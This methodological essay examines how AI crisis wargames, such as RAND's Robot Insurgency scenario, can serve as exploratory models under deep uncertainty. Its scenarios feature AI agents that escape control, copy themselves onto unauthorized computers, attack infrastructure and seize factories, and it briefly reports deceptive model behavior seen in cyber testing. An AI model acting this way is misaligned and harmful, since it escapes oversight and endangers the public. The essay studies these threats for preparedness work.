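# Strategic games as exploratory models: designing and judging AI crisis games under deep uncertainty

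## What exploratory modeling is and why it might apply to games

In a strategic game, people play governments, firms or other actors, make decisions in those roles and face the consequences. The term covers military wargames as well as tabletop exercises, in which a group talks through a crisis. An AI crisis game is a strategic game about an emergency or contest caused by advanced AI, including one in which people have lost control over AI systems. Exploratory modeling comes from analysts who used computer simulations to advise on policy. They run many plausible models, or one model under many assumptions, to reason about a system whose behavior nobody can predict. Designers of AI crisis games have the same difficulty with prediction, which is the main reason to ask whether the method also works for games with human players.

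### What happens in a game

The RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, runs a series of AI crisis games called Infinite Potential. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs (single playings) of one of these games. The game takes two hours, and players don't need to prepare.

The designers begin with a scenario, a written account of the situation the players will face. It is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world the players know apart from the events the designers have added. A game also gives players roles, so they have to act within the scenario. By contrast, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026) reports on five AI futures that the UK Government Office for Science published for testing policy, which officials could think about without having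 to act in them. In Robot Insurgency, 10 to 16 people play the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator chairs the meeting as National Security Advisor. Players represent the interests of their office but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a huge cyberattack that has struck autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. In Los Angeles, 26 people are dead. Nobody knows who carried out the attack. The players ask questions, argue about objectives and agree on advice for the president, which is their move. The second turn is set a week later. The players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through systems worldwide and have begun to take control of factories. They review their earlier advice and give new advice.

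Adjudication is the use of rules or judgment to decide what the players' moves bring about. If a team orders data centers offline, an umpire, a rulebook or a computer model has to determine whether the operators comply and whether copies of the agents survive elsewhere. RAND's designers used very little adjudication. They had developed the scenario for both turns beforehand, so the second briefing contained much the same news whatever the players had recommended in the first turn.

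Finally, the facilitator asks the players to judge their first responses in light of the second turn, and some groups also work backward to what might have prevented the crisis. Notetakers record all of this. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs and write an after-action report. In this series, the report lists the judgments the discussion depended on and the capabilities and plans that players wished they had.

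AI companies now hold broadly similar exercises. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access, power or water. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss and work through a range of scenarios, while Anthropic declined to comment. Much of the planning is political, especially how to educate members of Congress before such an event. Governments take part too. RAND invited serving officials from the US Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies, among others, to Robot Insurgency. Members of Congress spent part of July 2026 in a Taiwan crisis exercise with AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to *Lawmakers get taste of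 AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) drew on ten exercises with 119 participants for a single scenario, the accidental release of an AI-designed virus, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the center's total in the hundreds.

### Why AI crises fall under deep uncertainty

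Deep uncertainty exists when the parties do not know, or do not agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how likely the key inputs are. Robert Lempert, a RAND researcher who has done much to develop the subject, defines it in nearly the same way. Kwakkel, in *Managing deep uncertainty*, adds disagreement about how much the various outcomes matter. A motor insurer faces ordinary uncertainty, because it can use decades of claims to estimate how many drivers will crash, even though it cannot say which ones. Under deep uncertainty, in Kwakkel's account, analysts can list plausible futures and plausible models of the system but have no defensible way to rank them by likelihood or importance.

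AI crises fit the definition fairly well, first because there is no historical record of a major one. Curi described the first significant real-world harm from unsafe AI as still to come. There have been smaller incidents. One hacker allegedly used AI tools to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, and the UK's AI Security Institute found "novel and potentially deceptive" behavior in Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber testing, as reported in Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026). These incidents are evidence of what attackers and models can do, but they are poor evidence of how a government would cope with agents that had spread through its power grid, because no government has faced that situation.

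Experts also disagree about mechanisms. According to Curi, company planners worry both about a swarm of agents that escapes from an internal test and about a person who finds an unexpected use for a model already on sale. In Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026), an invited researcher acknowledges that well-known AI agents went on a hacking spree in 2026 but maintains that agents do not go rogue. The dispute matters for policy, since a defense against escaping software may do little against a criminal who subscribes to a model. RAND's games concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), by one definition an AI that can do every intellectual task a person can, but Smith and colleagues concede that people do not agree on what the term means. In another RAND game, about a Chinese crash program and an American firm that says it already has AGI, this disagreement affected the advice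 players gave. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that players who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting lead wanted a more aggressive response.

Many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months, and many leading researchers and executives regard one as inevitable. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company does not treat its scenarios that way. An analyst's estimate of the probability for the coming year would therefore depend on which of these sources the analyst believed.

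The label "deeply uncertain" is easy to overuse, though. A reader of Kwakkel's essay objected that people often apply it to problems when they have not tried hard enough to agree, and that they usually have some grounds for thinking one scenario more likely than another. Kwakkel partly agreed, accepting that not every decision involves deep uncertainty and that many decision problems mix deeply uncertain factors with others that ordinary risk analysis can handle. The same must hold for AI crises. The players in Robot Insurgency did not know which infrastructure to protect first, but they could at least start from the Department of Homeland Security's existing list of critical sectors. Rates of AI-assisted theft may become an ordinary statistic as cases accumulate. The label therefore applies to particular inputs, such as what an uncontrolled agent would try to do, and a game's designers have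 to say which ones they mean.

### Bankes on prediction and exploration

*Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992), which Steven Bankes wrote at RAND for the US Army, makes the case for exploratory modeling and opens with a fable. The Joint Chiefs of Staff order the definitive combat simulation. The best experts and programmers include every factor that might matter, and the finished model has several million lines of code and hundreds of thousands of input settings. It gives splendid demonstrations, but it runs so slowly and takes so long to set up that its owners can try only a few cases, and nobody can quite explain why it produces a given result. When critics find unrealistic outputs, the owners add more detail. Eventually the model becomes too unwieldy to use, and work starts on its successor.

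Bankes argued that such failures occur because experiments can't check the models' predictions, and he rejected the usual explanations of poor software tools and sheer size. Digital wind tunnels and the codes that simulate nuclear explosions are also very large, and some are written in old-fashioned FORTRAN, but they have worked extremely well. In his view, this is because their predictions can be checked by experiment. Nobody can stage a world war several times to check a combat model. History may also offer too few comparable cases, the theory may be immature, or the starting conditions may be guesswork, and in a strongly nonlinear system a small input error can change the result greatly. Partial checks, such as testing one component against data, narrow the uncertainty but don't make the whole model fit for prediction.

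Bankes therefore argued that policy models go wrong because people build and read them as predictive when nobody has validated them or can. Much of the fable follows from that mistake. Builders who cannot earn trust through correct predictions try to earn it by making the model more complete, so it grows. Bankes called this false reductionism, since no amount of detail can validate a model. Builders also tend to model in detail whatever they know how to model and leave out the rest, which biases the answer. The client then gets a seemingly certain answer to a problem that nobody understands well.

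Bankes recommended using the computer differently. Suppose a model computes an outcome *y* from an action *a* and a set of uncertain inputs *u*, so that *y* = *f*(*a*, *u*). Predictive use requires the right *f* and a good estimate of *u*; the analyst then computes *y* for each action and picks the action with the best outcome. In exploratory use, the analyst accepts that there are several candidates for *f* and a wide range for *u*, and computes *y* for many combinations. Each combination of assumptions is a case, and all the cases together form an ensemble. Each *y* is the answer to a what-if question rather than a forecast. For Bankes, that answer gives information about the model, and the analyst must establish by other means how it bears on the world. The analyst looks for patterns across the ensemble, such as whether an action turns out tolerably in nearly every case or only where one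 assumption holds.

If no model is the true one, Bankes reasoned, there is no need to have only one. Analysts should start from the question they want to answer, build the smallest model that serves it, and build another when the question changes. Early models can be crude. They show which factors affect the answer, and only those factors need more detail in the next round. The study then produces an argument, and a model run may supply one step by showing what follows from a set of assumptions. Bankes compared the computer to a blackboard, on which people work out an argument that must afterwards persuade on its own merits. He allowed several forms of such argument, some of which need only a single plausible case. The abstract of his 1993 paper in *Operations Research*, *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis*, again contrasts exploration with consolidating knowledge into a package that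 analysts use to predict. Models of the latter kind have since been called "consolidative."

Over the next two decades, exploratory modeling became one root of a larger field. Bankes, Lempert and others combined it with the search for robust strategies, which perform acceptably over a wide range of cases even if they are best in none. *Robust policy analysis for complex open systems* traces this work through publications from 1996, 2002 and 2003. The work led to robust decision making (RDM), a procedure that tests strategies over many cases, finds where they fail and revises them. Lempert describes RDM as a reversal of the usual order of analysis. Analysts start with a proposed strategy and look for the conditions that break it, rather than predicting the future and then choosing the best action for it. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) is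 a short public summary of the idea. Kwakkel counts RDM as one of a family of methods, now known as decision making under deep uncertainty, which planners use for water, transport and adaptation to climate change. Lempert (2025) continued to criticize forecasting in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, arguing that predictions made under such conditions can often undermine trust and get in the way of good decisions.

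### From computer models to human players

Bankes wrote about computer models, and only about those that support analytic studies. In a footnote he set aside other uses of computer models, including gaming systems for training. He did not consider whether a game with human players could itself serve as an exploratory model, so treating one that way extends his method and needs an argument.

There is a decent case for treating AI crisis games as exploratory models. A game about rogue AI agents, like a model of a world war, cannot be validated. It can also be misread in the same way, because a vivid briefing and a table of serving officials can give a scenario authority, as engineering data did for the Joint Chiefs' simulation. The people who run these games already describe them in terms close to Bankes's. Smith and colleagues recommend gaming for problems in which the important factors and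 the relations between them are still unknown. Rich Girven, who writes for RAND about the series, gives its goal as "not prediction but preparedness" and says the sessions show how people deal with deep uncertainty. The format also fits, since a two-hour game built around one crisis is much closer to Bankes's small model than to his huge one.

One result from Robot Insurgency looks like an exploratory finding because it sorts advice by assumption without claiming which assumption is true. In the first turn, the players did not know who had attacked, so they reasoned through the possibilities. If China had done it, they saw an act of war and wanted to preempt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had, they wanted a broad coalition that included China, and if a rogue AI had, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They judged these responses incompatible.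 They then identified steps worth taking whoever was responsible, such as hardening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised. However, the game had no way to calculate whether hardened defenses would have held, so the players' view that they were worth having is informed opinion, which is much weaker than a computed outcome.

A game with human players is also harder to vary in a controlled way than a program. An analyst can rerun a program with one input changed and attribute the difference in the result to that input. Smith and colleagues ran their scenario with four different groups. One consisted entirely of current or former government officials, while another had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. They also made small changes to the scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion. If two groups disagreed,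 the cause could be the players, the edits or something someone happened to say early on. Repeating the scenario with new players also didn't change the designers' assumptions about the AI. In every run, the agents spread around the world within about a week and never communicated with anyone. A designer who wanted to know how much the advice depended on that silence would have to write a version in which the agents negotiate.

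No game program will cover as many cases as a computer model can. Five uncertain inputs with three settings each make 243 combinations, which a small computer model can easily run. Girven counted 52 game sessions in about a year, spread over nine scenarios, and they took more than 1,400 hours of players' time. Game designers therefore have to choose a few cases and be able to defend the choice. Unlike Bankes's models, however, games involve experienced people who raise objections and options that the designers had not thought of. How much that is worth depends on what evidence a game gives when nobody reads it as a forecast, and on what its designers must do differently to justify reading it that way.

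## Deciding what the game is meant to show

A game's value as evidence depends on the argument it is meant to support, so its designer has to choose the argument before writing the scenario. Suppose an agency doubts a plan to contain runaway AI agents by disconnecting data centers. If the agency wants to show that the plan will fail, the game should give the plan every advantage, because a failure under favorable conditions is hard to explain away. If it wants to learn how the plan could go wrong, the opposing players should be free to undermine the plan however they like. One game can't serve both purposes well, and a designer who starts from an exciting scenario will probably produce a game that serves neither.

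### The argument as the product

Bankes took this view of computer models, where a run supplies at most one link in an argument, of the form "if X, then Y." "The argument is the central result," he wrote, and he thought one could often leave the model out of it altogether.

A game links X to Y more loosely than a program, which computes Y from X. In a game, some of Y comes from the players, and the rest comes from the scenario's text and the umpire's rulings. Only the players' part is an observation. If the agents' spread abroad is written into the second briefing, it can't be reported as a finding. Players go through all of it as one story, though, and may well remember it as one.

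Researchers at RAND developed a method, called "credible uses", that starts from the decision a study is meant to support. The analyst names that decision and ties it explicitly to particular experiments, which may use software alone, people in simulators or troops in the field. Dewar, Bankes and Hodges (1996), in *Credible Uses of the Distributed Interactive Simulation (DIS) System*, dealt with a military technology that links simulators, some of them with people at the controls. Lucas, Bankes and Vye (1998), in *Improving the Analytic Contribution of Advanced Warfighting Experiments*, applied the method to an Army experiment called Focused Dispatch.

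For an AI crisis game, the decision might be whether to give an official the legal power to order data centers offline. Somebody then has to say which result would count for the law and which would count against it. If nobody can name a result that would change a vote, there is no point in playing the game for that purpose. Scarce runs are another reason to do this early. Kerchner, Friel and Lucas (1996) warned in *Understanding the Air Force's Capability to Effectively Apply Advanced Distributed Simulation* that analysts get too few runs of such simulations to make up their strategy afterward.

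One of the researchers behind "credible uses" had already sorted out the possible purposes. Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, calls a model bad if data contradict it, if some part of it is grossly implausible, or if it is conjecture that data neither support nor contradict. He put most combat models in this class, and AI crisis games surely belong there as well. He allowed such models six legitimate uses:

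- keeping the books, for example by condensing masses of data;
- running inside an automatic management system whose performance people can measure directly;
- carrying an a fortiori argument, in which a conclusion that holds in an easy case must hold all the more in the real one;
- helping people to think and to form hypotheses;
- helping to sell an idea that the model merely illustrates;
- training people to behave in a certain way.

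Each use has its own test, which often has little to do with realism. Some railroad simulators run a zebra pattern past the driver's side windows instead of simulated telegraph poles, which flicker and distract the trainee. The simulator passes if the trainee learns to drive. An exercise that shows legislators what an AI-enabled cyberattack might involve either trains them or sells an idea, and both are legitimate uses. The problem arises when someone later cites the exercise as evidence that a policy works. Hodges compared the warning such models should carry to an architect telling clients not to try living in the scale model.

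Schwabe (1994) wrote in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming* that gaming is not a method for finding solutions and that a good game increases understanding. That is fair, but a sponsor can't check increased understanding the way they can check an argument with stated premises. Hodges and Bankes between them describe five kinds of argument that an unvalidated model can support.

### One run against a general claim

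The least demanding of these needs only one run. If someone claims that a statement is true in every plausible case, a game that presents one plausible case in which it is false refutes the claim. Bankes called this an existence proof and thought that a single plausible model could disprove a mistaken common-sense belief.

A game might be meant to test the claim that, in every plausible crisis, officials will be able to identify the attacker while a response would still help. In most such games, a run in which officials have to act while still guessing doesn't refute this claim, because the designers themselves decided how long identification would take when they wrote a briefing in which nobody knows who attacked. The players only judge when they can't wait any longer to respond, and they could be mistaken about that. The run is therefore some evidence about the pressure to respond, but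 not about how long an investigation takes. The designer needs forensic specialists and the record of past cyberattacks to estimate that.

A critic can defeat the argument by showing that the case could not occur or that a bad ruling by the umpire produced the result. The defender of the claim can also weaken it to say that officials will *usually* know in time, which a single run cannot refute. This concession still helps the other side, because a plan that relied on early identification now needs a fallback, and the defender must estimate how often officials will know in time. Under deep uncertainty, that estimate will be hard to defend.

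### Whether the case could happen

The premise most open to attack is that the case is plausible. A scenario combines assumptions that may each be possible alone but not together. For example, attackers could leave no trace, and they could seize the water and power systems of several cities. But every system they touch gives them another chance to leave a trace, so whether they could do both at once is a technical question that a designer can't settle by writing both into a briefing.

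Hodges reports a case of this from combat modeling. In some simple models, a force withdraws once the ratio of enemy to friendly strength passes a threshold. Each assumption in such a model can look sensible on its own. Yet some of his colleagues found that minute changes in some inputs cause large swings in the outcome, which contradicted what modelers believed about combat. Modelers would have to give up either the combination of assumptions or the belief.

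Philosophers of climate modeling, notably Gregor Betz, have faced the same difficulty. Climate models contain assumptions that their builders know to be false. The objection is that a run shows an outcome to be possible only if the model's assumptions could all be true together, and the run can't establish that by itself. The problem is worse for games, in which a dozen people stand in for a government and two hours stand in for a week. Taken strictly, the objection means that no game has ever produced a counterexample.

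That seems too strong. Many false assumptions are harmless because the result doesn't depend on them, and a designer can sometimes check whether it does. In the attribution example, the short clock is an obvious assumption to check, since players who say they can't wait may be reacting to the two-hour session. Giving another group twice as long to talk would help show whether they are.

A second reply is to judge the outcome instead of the assumptions. Katzav proposes that a statement is called possible, in the relevant sense, when nobody knows it to be false and it is consistent with at least approximate knowledge of the basic way things are. "Officials had to respond before they knew the attacker" can pass that test even if the game that prompted it was heavily simplified. People who know about investigations, networks and government have to apply the test, and some of them may be among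 the players. Edward Parson's 1996 essay on what games can teach examined four purposes, including the integration of knowledge, according to the blog A Horse of Peas in *Parson* (2007). A network engineer who says during play that two parts of the scenario don't fit together is helping to integrate knowledge, so the notetakers should record the objection and not treat it as a disruption.

Betz describes a dilemma between modal inductivism and modal falsificationism, which place the burden of proof differently. Roughly, the inductivist accepts a possibility only after somebody has shown that it fits existing knowledge, while the falsificationist accepts it until somebody has shown that it doesn't. Betz proposes recognizing several kinds of possibility, with different methods for each. It seems reasonable for policymakers to choose a standard according to the stakes. For example, an unrefuted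 scenario is enough reason to write a cheap fallback plan, but not to rebuild the power grid.

These replies don't make clear what a run adds if outside experts must judge the outcome possible anyway, since a novelist could have supplied the same case. Betz suggests that in some disciplines simulations may contribute most to the creative methods, and that is probably true of games as well. But unlike a novel, a run shows that particular people, given a particular briefing, chose to act. Using that evidence doesn't require a theory of possibility, only some reason to think that they would behave similarly in office.

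Calling an outcome "possible" also doesn't show how seriously to take it. *A possibilistic epistemology of climate modeling*, a 2022 conference abstract, therefore adds the question of how remote the possibility is. For AI crises, that question rarely has a good answer. Dethier, in *Against "Possibilist" Interpretations of Climate Models*, argues that the whole approach is undermotivated, conflicts with successful practice in climate science and cannot correct for known biases. The objection about bias is quite serious for games. If designers favor dramatic scenarios, or players take risks that they would avoid at work, calling the result "merely possible" does not correct the bias. Dethier would instead interpret the models probabilistically in at least some cases. That is much harder with games, because designers of AI crisis games have nothing like the long record of observations that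 climate scientists can compare their models with.

### Failure under favorable assumptions

An a fortiori argument asks more of the designer but leaves the critic less room. Write *s*(*x*) for how well a strategy does under conditions *x*, and let *g* be the generous conditions set by the game. The argument has three premises:

1. The strategy fails under *g*.
2. Actual conditions are no better than *g* in any respect that matters.
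3. Making conditions worse never raises *s*.

If a strategy fails in a game, and the game is easier on it than reality would be, then the strategy will fail in practice. Hodges divides the argument in the same way, although he states it for a policy that comes out ahead. One of his examples is JANUS, a combat simulation in which a proposed exotic weapon works exactly as advertised and nothing goes wrong by accident. Real combat would be harder on the weapon, so if it does badly in JANUS, it should be rejected. A weapon that does well there may still be useless, so the simulation can support only a decision not to buy.

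To support a strategy, the analyst has to test it under assumptions that favor its rivals. Hodges's example is the supply of aircraft parts. Standard models assume that parts fail more predictably than they really do, which favors a supply system built on forecasts. If a flexible system does better even in those models, its advantage should be larger in real life.

An AI crisis game could test the data center plan this way. The designers assume in the plan's favor that the players know from the first minute that AI agents are responsible, that the president has clear legal authority, and that every American operator obeys at once. Suppose the players still can't agree on a list of sites in time, because hospitals and banks depend on the same machines. Real officials would know less and have less control, so they would presumably do no better.

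The third premise is the one qualified by "presumably", and such arguments tend to be weakest there. In a real emergency, frightened operators might shut the system down without waiting for an order, as the obedient operators in the game did. The assumption of obedience, which looked favorable to the plan, would then have hurt it, and the argument would fail. The designer has to check whether each generous assumption really helps the plan. Hodges warned that this gets harder as a model grows, because there are more unknown quantities to set in the right direction, so a small game is better here.

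The players also have to be at least as capable as the people who would handle the real crisis, since a failure by an inexperienced team proves little. One run might be enough if the cause of the failure is clear from the notes. But a weak chair can make any meeting fail, so repeating the failure with a second strong team is worth the expense.

Games built for training can badly mislead analysts who use them to test plans. At the US Army's National Training Center, visiting brigades fight a very skilled home team that knows the terrain, because the trainers want mistakes to have painful consequences. Hodges points out that the home team's unrealistic advantage makes the center less useful for analysis, since a brigade may lose because of that advantage rather than a flaw in Army doctrine. An AI crisis game in which the AI anticipates every move has the same defect. Officials may learn humility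 from it, but the defeat of their plan is very weak evidence that the plan was bad.

### Worst cases and conclusions that always hold

A catalog of worst cases helps a decision maker choose between options without estimating how likely anything is. If the catalog contains the worst plausible case for each option, one option's worst case is less bad than any other's, and the decision maker cares above all about avoiding disaster, they should choose that option. In the notation used earlier for models, where *y* is the outcome of action *a* under uncertain inputs *u*, this means choosing the *a* whose lowest value of *y*(*a*, *u*) in the catalog is highest.

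After a suspected escape of AI agents, for instance, officials could shut down all the data centers in a region or isolate only a few. The worst case for the broad shutdown might be a false alarm in which hospital patients die because of the shutdown, while the worst case for the narrow one might be a surviving copy that nobody notices until it has spread. The designer needs at least one run for each option, and usually several, because nobody knows beforehand which case will turn out worst. Opposing players are useful because their job is to find weaknesses in a plan. *Robust policy analysis for complex open systems* describes a similar search with software. Whenever an option has withstood every challenge so far, the analysts look for a harder one, either by automated search or by asking people to invent it.

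The argument would fail if there were a worse case that nobody thought to play. It would also fail if the catalog included an absurd case, because the rule uses only the lowest outcome, and one absurd case can determine it. Each case therefore needs the same outside support as a counterexample. A scenario in which every option ends in ruin has a different problem, because it gives no reason to prefer any option. Bankes and his colleagues dealt with this by measuring regret, which is how much worse an option does in a case than the best option for that case.

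The most ambitious use of a game is to support a claim that something holds in *every* plausible case. For example, a game might be used to argue that officials need a way to reach the AI companies' security staff that doesn't rely on the affected networks, whoever is behind the attack and whatever the agents want. The premises are that the need arose in every case played and that those cases cover the plausible ones. This takes at least one run for each case. The designer also has to show that no plausible case is missing, which is far harder than showing that one case is plausible. The four playings of RAND's Robot Insurgency would count as roughly a single case, since the agents behaved alike in all of them.

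Bankes conceded that nobody can search all plausible models, and *Robust policy analysis* accepts that a claim about a whole ensemble rests, by induction, on a finite sample, so one good counterexample is enough to defeat it. The claim is more secure if the players can explain *why* it holds. Here, the reason is that any response involving a company requires somebody to contact it, and the attack has made the usual channels unsafe. The claim then rests mainly on a reason that anyone can examine, and designers can use further runs to look for exceptions. They could try a version in which the companies have already disabled their own agents and the government has nothing to ask of them. If officials still needed the line, the claim would be stronger; otherwise, the designers would have to narrow it.

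### Suggesting hypotheses and testing them

The most modest argument from a game is that players did something nobody expected, and that a hypothesis that would explain it is worth checking by another method. *Wargames & the Scientific Method*, an Air War College paper (Murphy, 2017), links this to what the philosopher Charles Peirce called abduction, reasoning from the evidence to the explanation that would best account for it. Suppose a team that hears "60 percent likely to be China" argues for much longer than a team that hears no estimate. Perhaps numerical estimates slow officials down. Researchers could look for the same effect in the records of past cyber incidents or in a survey experiment.

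One run of a game is enough to suggest a hypothesis, which must be plausible even if the scenario is not. To show how little a model has to do for this purpose, Hodges joked that analysts could prepare briefing charts with blanks for the numbers and pay his 15-year-old nephew to fill them in. They would throw away any set of charts they couldn't explain and keep the rest as suggestions. These would have the same logical standing as suggestions from a combat model, at a fraction of the cost. He therefore judged this use by its efficiency, meaning how many good ideas it produced for the resources spent. A designer who wants only hypotheses should be able to say why a game with senior officials is a better source than, say, a week of interviews. The argument fails if the hypothesis fails its check, or if nobody can think of a check.

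Researchers have long disputed whether games can also do the testing. Parson thought them unsuitable for most experiments because researchers can't easily repeat them in a controlled way, as A Horse of Peas summarizes the 1996 essay. He was not hostile to games. He wrote *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?* (1996), which calls for unconventional methods, for a project that had set out to explore gaming. Kerchner and colleagues found related problems in simulations with human participants: people learn as they go and exploit the system's quirks, samples are small, and nobody can reproduce a run exactly. Jon Compton, at the Pentagon, even defined a wargame as a formal experiment for *generating* theory.

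Rubel (2022), in an essay first published in 2006, considers knowledge from a game valid if it corresponds to the real environment well enough to help solve problems. But Murphy reports that Rubel also called it "intellectually unsupportable" to treat separate games as data points and look for correlations, because games not designed for comparison differ in too many ways. Rubel added that players may do things in a game that they would not do in a war.

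Murphy answers that these objections would rule out too much other research. Social scientists compare cases that differ in time, place and culture, and psychologists draw conclusions from people who know they are in an experiment. He suspects that the critics expect a test to settle whether a hypothesis is true. He prefers the approach of the statistician Ronald Fisher, who wanted researchers to report how strongly the data count for or against a hypothesis and to combine that with other evidence. Under this approach, a game can contribute a little evidence even if it can't settle the question.

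Murphy is right that a game can be evidence, but his comparison with case studies makes games look somewhat stronger as evidence than they are. A historical case happened, whereas a designer made up much of what happens in a game, often with the hypothesis in mind. Rubel's objection applies to pooling games that were never designed to be pooled. It is much weaker against one game that a researcher plays repeatedly with a single planned change. Murphy calls the blanket rejection of games as evidence "hopelessly naïve", but he and Rubel are closer than that language suggests.

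Whether a game can test a hypothesis also depends on what the hypothesis is about. The Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford, holds that wargames are mainly valuable for understanding the choices that lead to an outcome, not for producing better data about the outcome itself. Players can, in principle, disprove a hypothesis about choices. To test the idea about numerical estimates, a researcher could write two briefings that differ in one sentence, randomly assign teams to them and time how long each team takes to decide. With enough teams, this would fairly test how such people handle such a sentence, but not how they would handle it in a real emergency. The game can't test whether AI agents would hide from investigators, however many teams play, because the agents do what the designers wrote in every run.

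## Turning the policy problem into a game

A designer who has settled on an argument still has to decide which parts of the policy problem go into the scenario, which ones the players control and which ones an umpire rules on. Analysts who use robust decision making do a similar job before they run any model. They meet the people with a stake in the decision and fill in four lists, which they call XLRM:

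- X, the uncertain factors outside the decision maker's control;
- L, the levers, meaning the actions the decision maker could take;
- R, the relationships that turn actions into outcomes;
- M, the measures of success.

Users of the framework usually credit it to *Shaping the next one hundred years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003). In the earlier formula *y* = *f*(*a*, *u*), X corresponds to *u*, L to *a* and R to *f*, and M determines which outcomes count as *y*.

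In an early study of climate policy, for example, Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should subsidize low-emission technology as well as tax carbon. X was thirty uncertain inputs, including the future cost of each energy technology. L was the tax and the subsidy. R was a computer model in which simulated producers choose a technology after hearing how it has worked for others. M was world economic output and emissions in the middle of the century. Laying out the problem this way lets two people who disagree about subsidies find out why. Better data may help if they disagree about the cost of solar power, but it won't if one cares more about growth and the other about emissions.

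### An invented example

The following example is invented, and none of its numbers describe a real system. AI agents built by an American company have begun copying themselves onto computers that nobody authorized them to use. A committee of US officials meets on days 1, 4 and 10 of the crisis, and the game ends on day 14. Four factors are uncertain, and each has three levels:

- **Attribution.** Investigators establish who or what is responsible within hours, within days, or not during the crisis.
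- **Spread.** When the committee first meets, the agents are running in one data center, in one country, or worldwide.
- **Cooperation.** Other major states give full, partial or no help with shutting down machines on their territory.
- **Shutdown procedure.** Data center operators have a procedure that they have tested, one that exists only as a draft, or none.

Three levels of four factors make 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 cases, more than anyone will play.

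The committee has two strategies. Under immediate network isolation, it orders every suspect data center and network link cut off at once, before anyone knows which machines the agents occupy. Under targeted containment with developers, officials and AI companies work together to find copies of the agents and shut down only the machines that host them. Isolation is quicker but also cuts off hospitals and water companies that use the same machines. Containment spares them but gives the agents more time.

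One official might say a strategy fails if any copy of the AI is still running outside its developer's control at the end of day 14, or if more than a million people go without power, water or emergency care for over 48 hours. Another might set the limit at 100,000 people, so the notetakers should record how many people were affected as well as whether the strategy failed.

| | In a computer study | In a game | In the invented example |
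|---|---|---|---|
| X | Uncertain inputs | Scenario facts that players can't change | Attribution, spread, cooperation, shutdown procedure |
| L | Actions the analyst enters | Options open to the players | Immediate isolation or targeted containment |
| R | The model's equations | Adjudication and the other players' behavior | Whether copies survive a shutdown; how companies react to an order |
| M | The model's outputs | Outcomes that the staff record | Copies left on day 14; people without essential services |

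Some entries could go in a different row. A tested shutdown procedure belongs in X for the committee, which can't create one in the middle of the crisis, but it is a lever for a legislator who could pay for drills this year. Cooperation belongs in R if somebody plays the Chinese government and is free to bargain, because China's help then results from play. To keep it in X, the designer has to tell that player how much help to give, which leaves the player with little to do. Spread is a scenario fact only on day 1, because after that it depends partly on what the committee did.

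A few things that affect a game don't fit anywhere in the table. *Wargame Pathologies* (2004), from CNA, a research organization that works with the US Navy, lists ten elements of a wargame, each a possible source of failure. The scenario, models, rules and participants fit fairly easily into XLRM, but "Culture & Environment" and the audience do not. If the official who wrote the containment plan is watching, the players may challenge it less, and an analyst who knows only the four lists would credit the result to the plan, so the staff should at least record who was present.

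### Where the mapping strains

A program applies the same R every time. In a game, the outcome of run *k* is closer to

*y*ₖ = *A*ₖ(*B*ₖ(*x*), *x*),

where *x* is the case, *B*ₖ is how the people in that run respond to it, and *A*ₖ is how the umpire turns their moves into results. A designer who writes the rules in advance can keep *A* the same from run to run. Nobody can do that with *B*. The designer sees one response from one group to one case and doesn't know what the same group would have done in another.

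Suppose one group plays targeted containment with a drafted shutdown procedure and needs nine days to contain the agents, while another plays it with a tested procedure and needs four. The five-day difference may be due to the procedure or to a better chair in the second group. The first group can't settle this by playing again with a tested procedure, because it already knows the scenario. It would recognize the signs of an AI attack in the first five minutes, so attribution within hours would no longer mean much.

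Designers can reduce the problem by having half the groups play the drafted procedure first and the other half play the tested one first. If practice only makes groups faster, the effect roughly cancels out. Varying the order doesn't help if the first play reveals information that must stay hidden for the second, so each group can be used only once for attribution.

Players also invent options that are not on the list of levers. The committee might offer operators immunity from lawsuits if they shut down early, or ask a rival company to use its own model to hunt for the copies. If the umpire forbids such moves, the game loses one of the main benefits of inviting experienced people, but allowing them may produce a run that tests neither strategy. The RAND analyst Paul Davis welcomed such additions in *Illustrating a Model-Game-Model Paradigm for Using Human Wargames in Analysis* (2017). He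 had first built a model of crisis planning for the Korean peninsula, and a game in Seoul then supplied options and considerations that the model lacked.

One workable compromise is to assign the opening strategy and leave the later turns free. The analyst then compares groups by the strategy they started with, much as medical researchers often compare patients by the treatment they were assigned, including those who stopped taking it. The comparison shows what tends to happen after officials *begin* with isolation, which is probably what a planner needs to know. The designer can list new options and offer the promising ones to later groups.

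Designers learn between runs too. As Smith and colleagues gained experience with Robot Insurgency, they adjusted both the scenario and the courses of action that fictional staffs presented to the players. This is sensible when the aim is a better discussion, but it means that both X and L may have changed slightly between groups. Anyone who wants to compare the groups therefore needs a dated copy of each version.

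### Whether a human game is a kind of model

Wargamers disagree about how seriously to take these difficulties. Davis described the division after a 2016 workshop, in remarks included in The Dupuy Institute's *Paul Davis (RAND) on Bugaboos*. One group of attendees believed "intuitively and viscerally" that human gaming, though powerful, is just a subset of modeling, while the other was equally convinced that gaming is very different from modeling.

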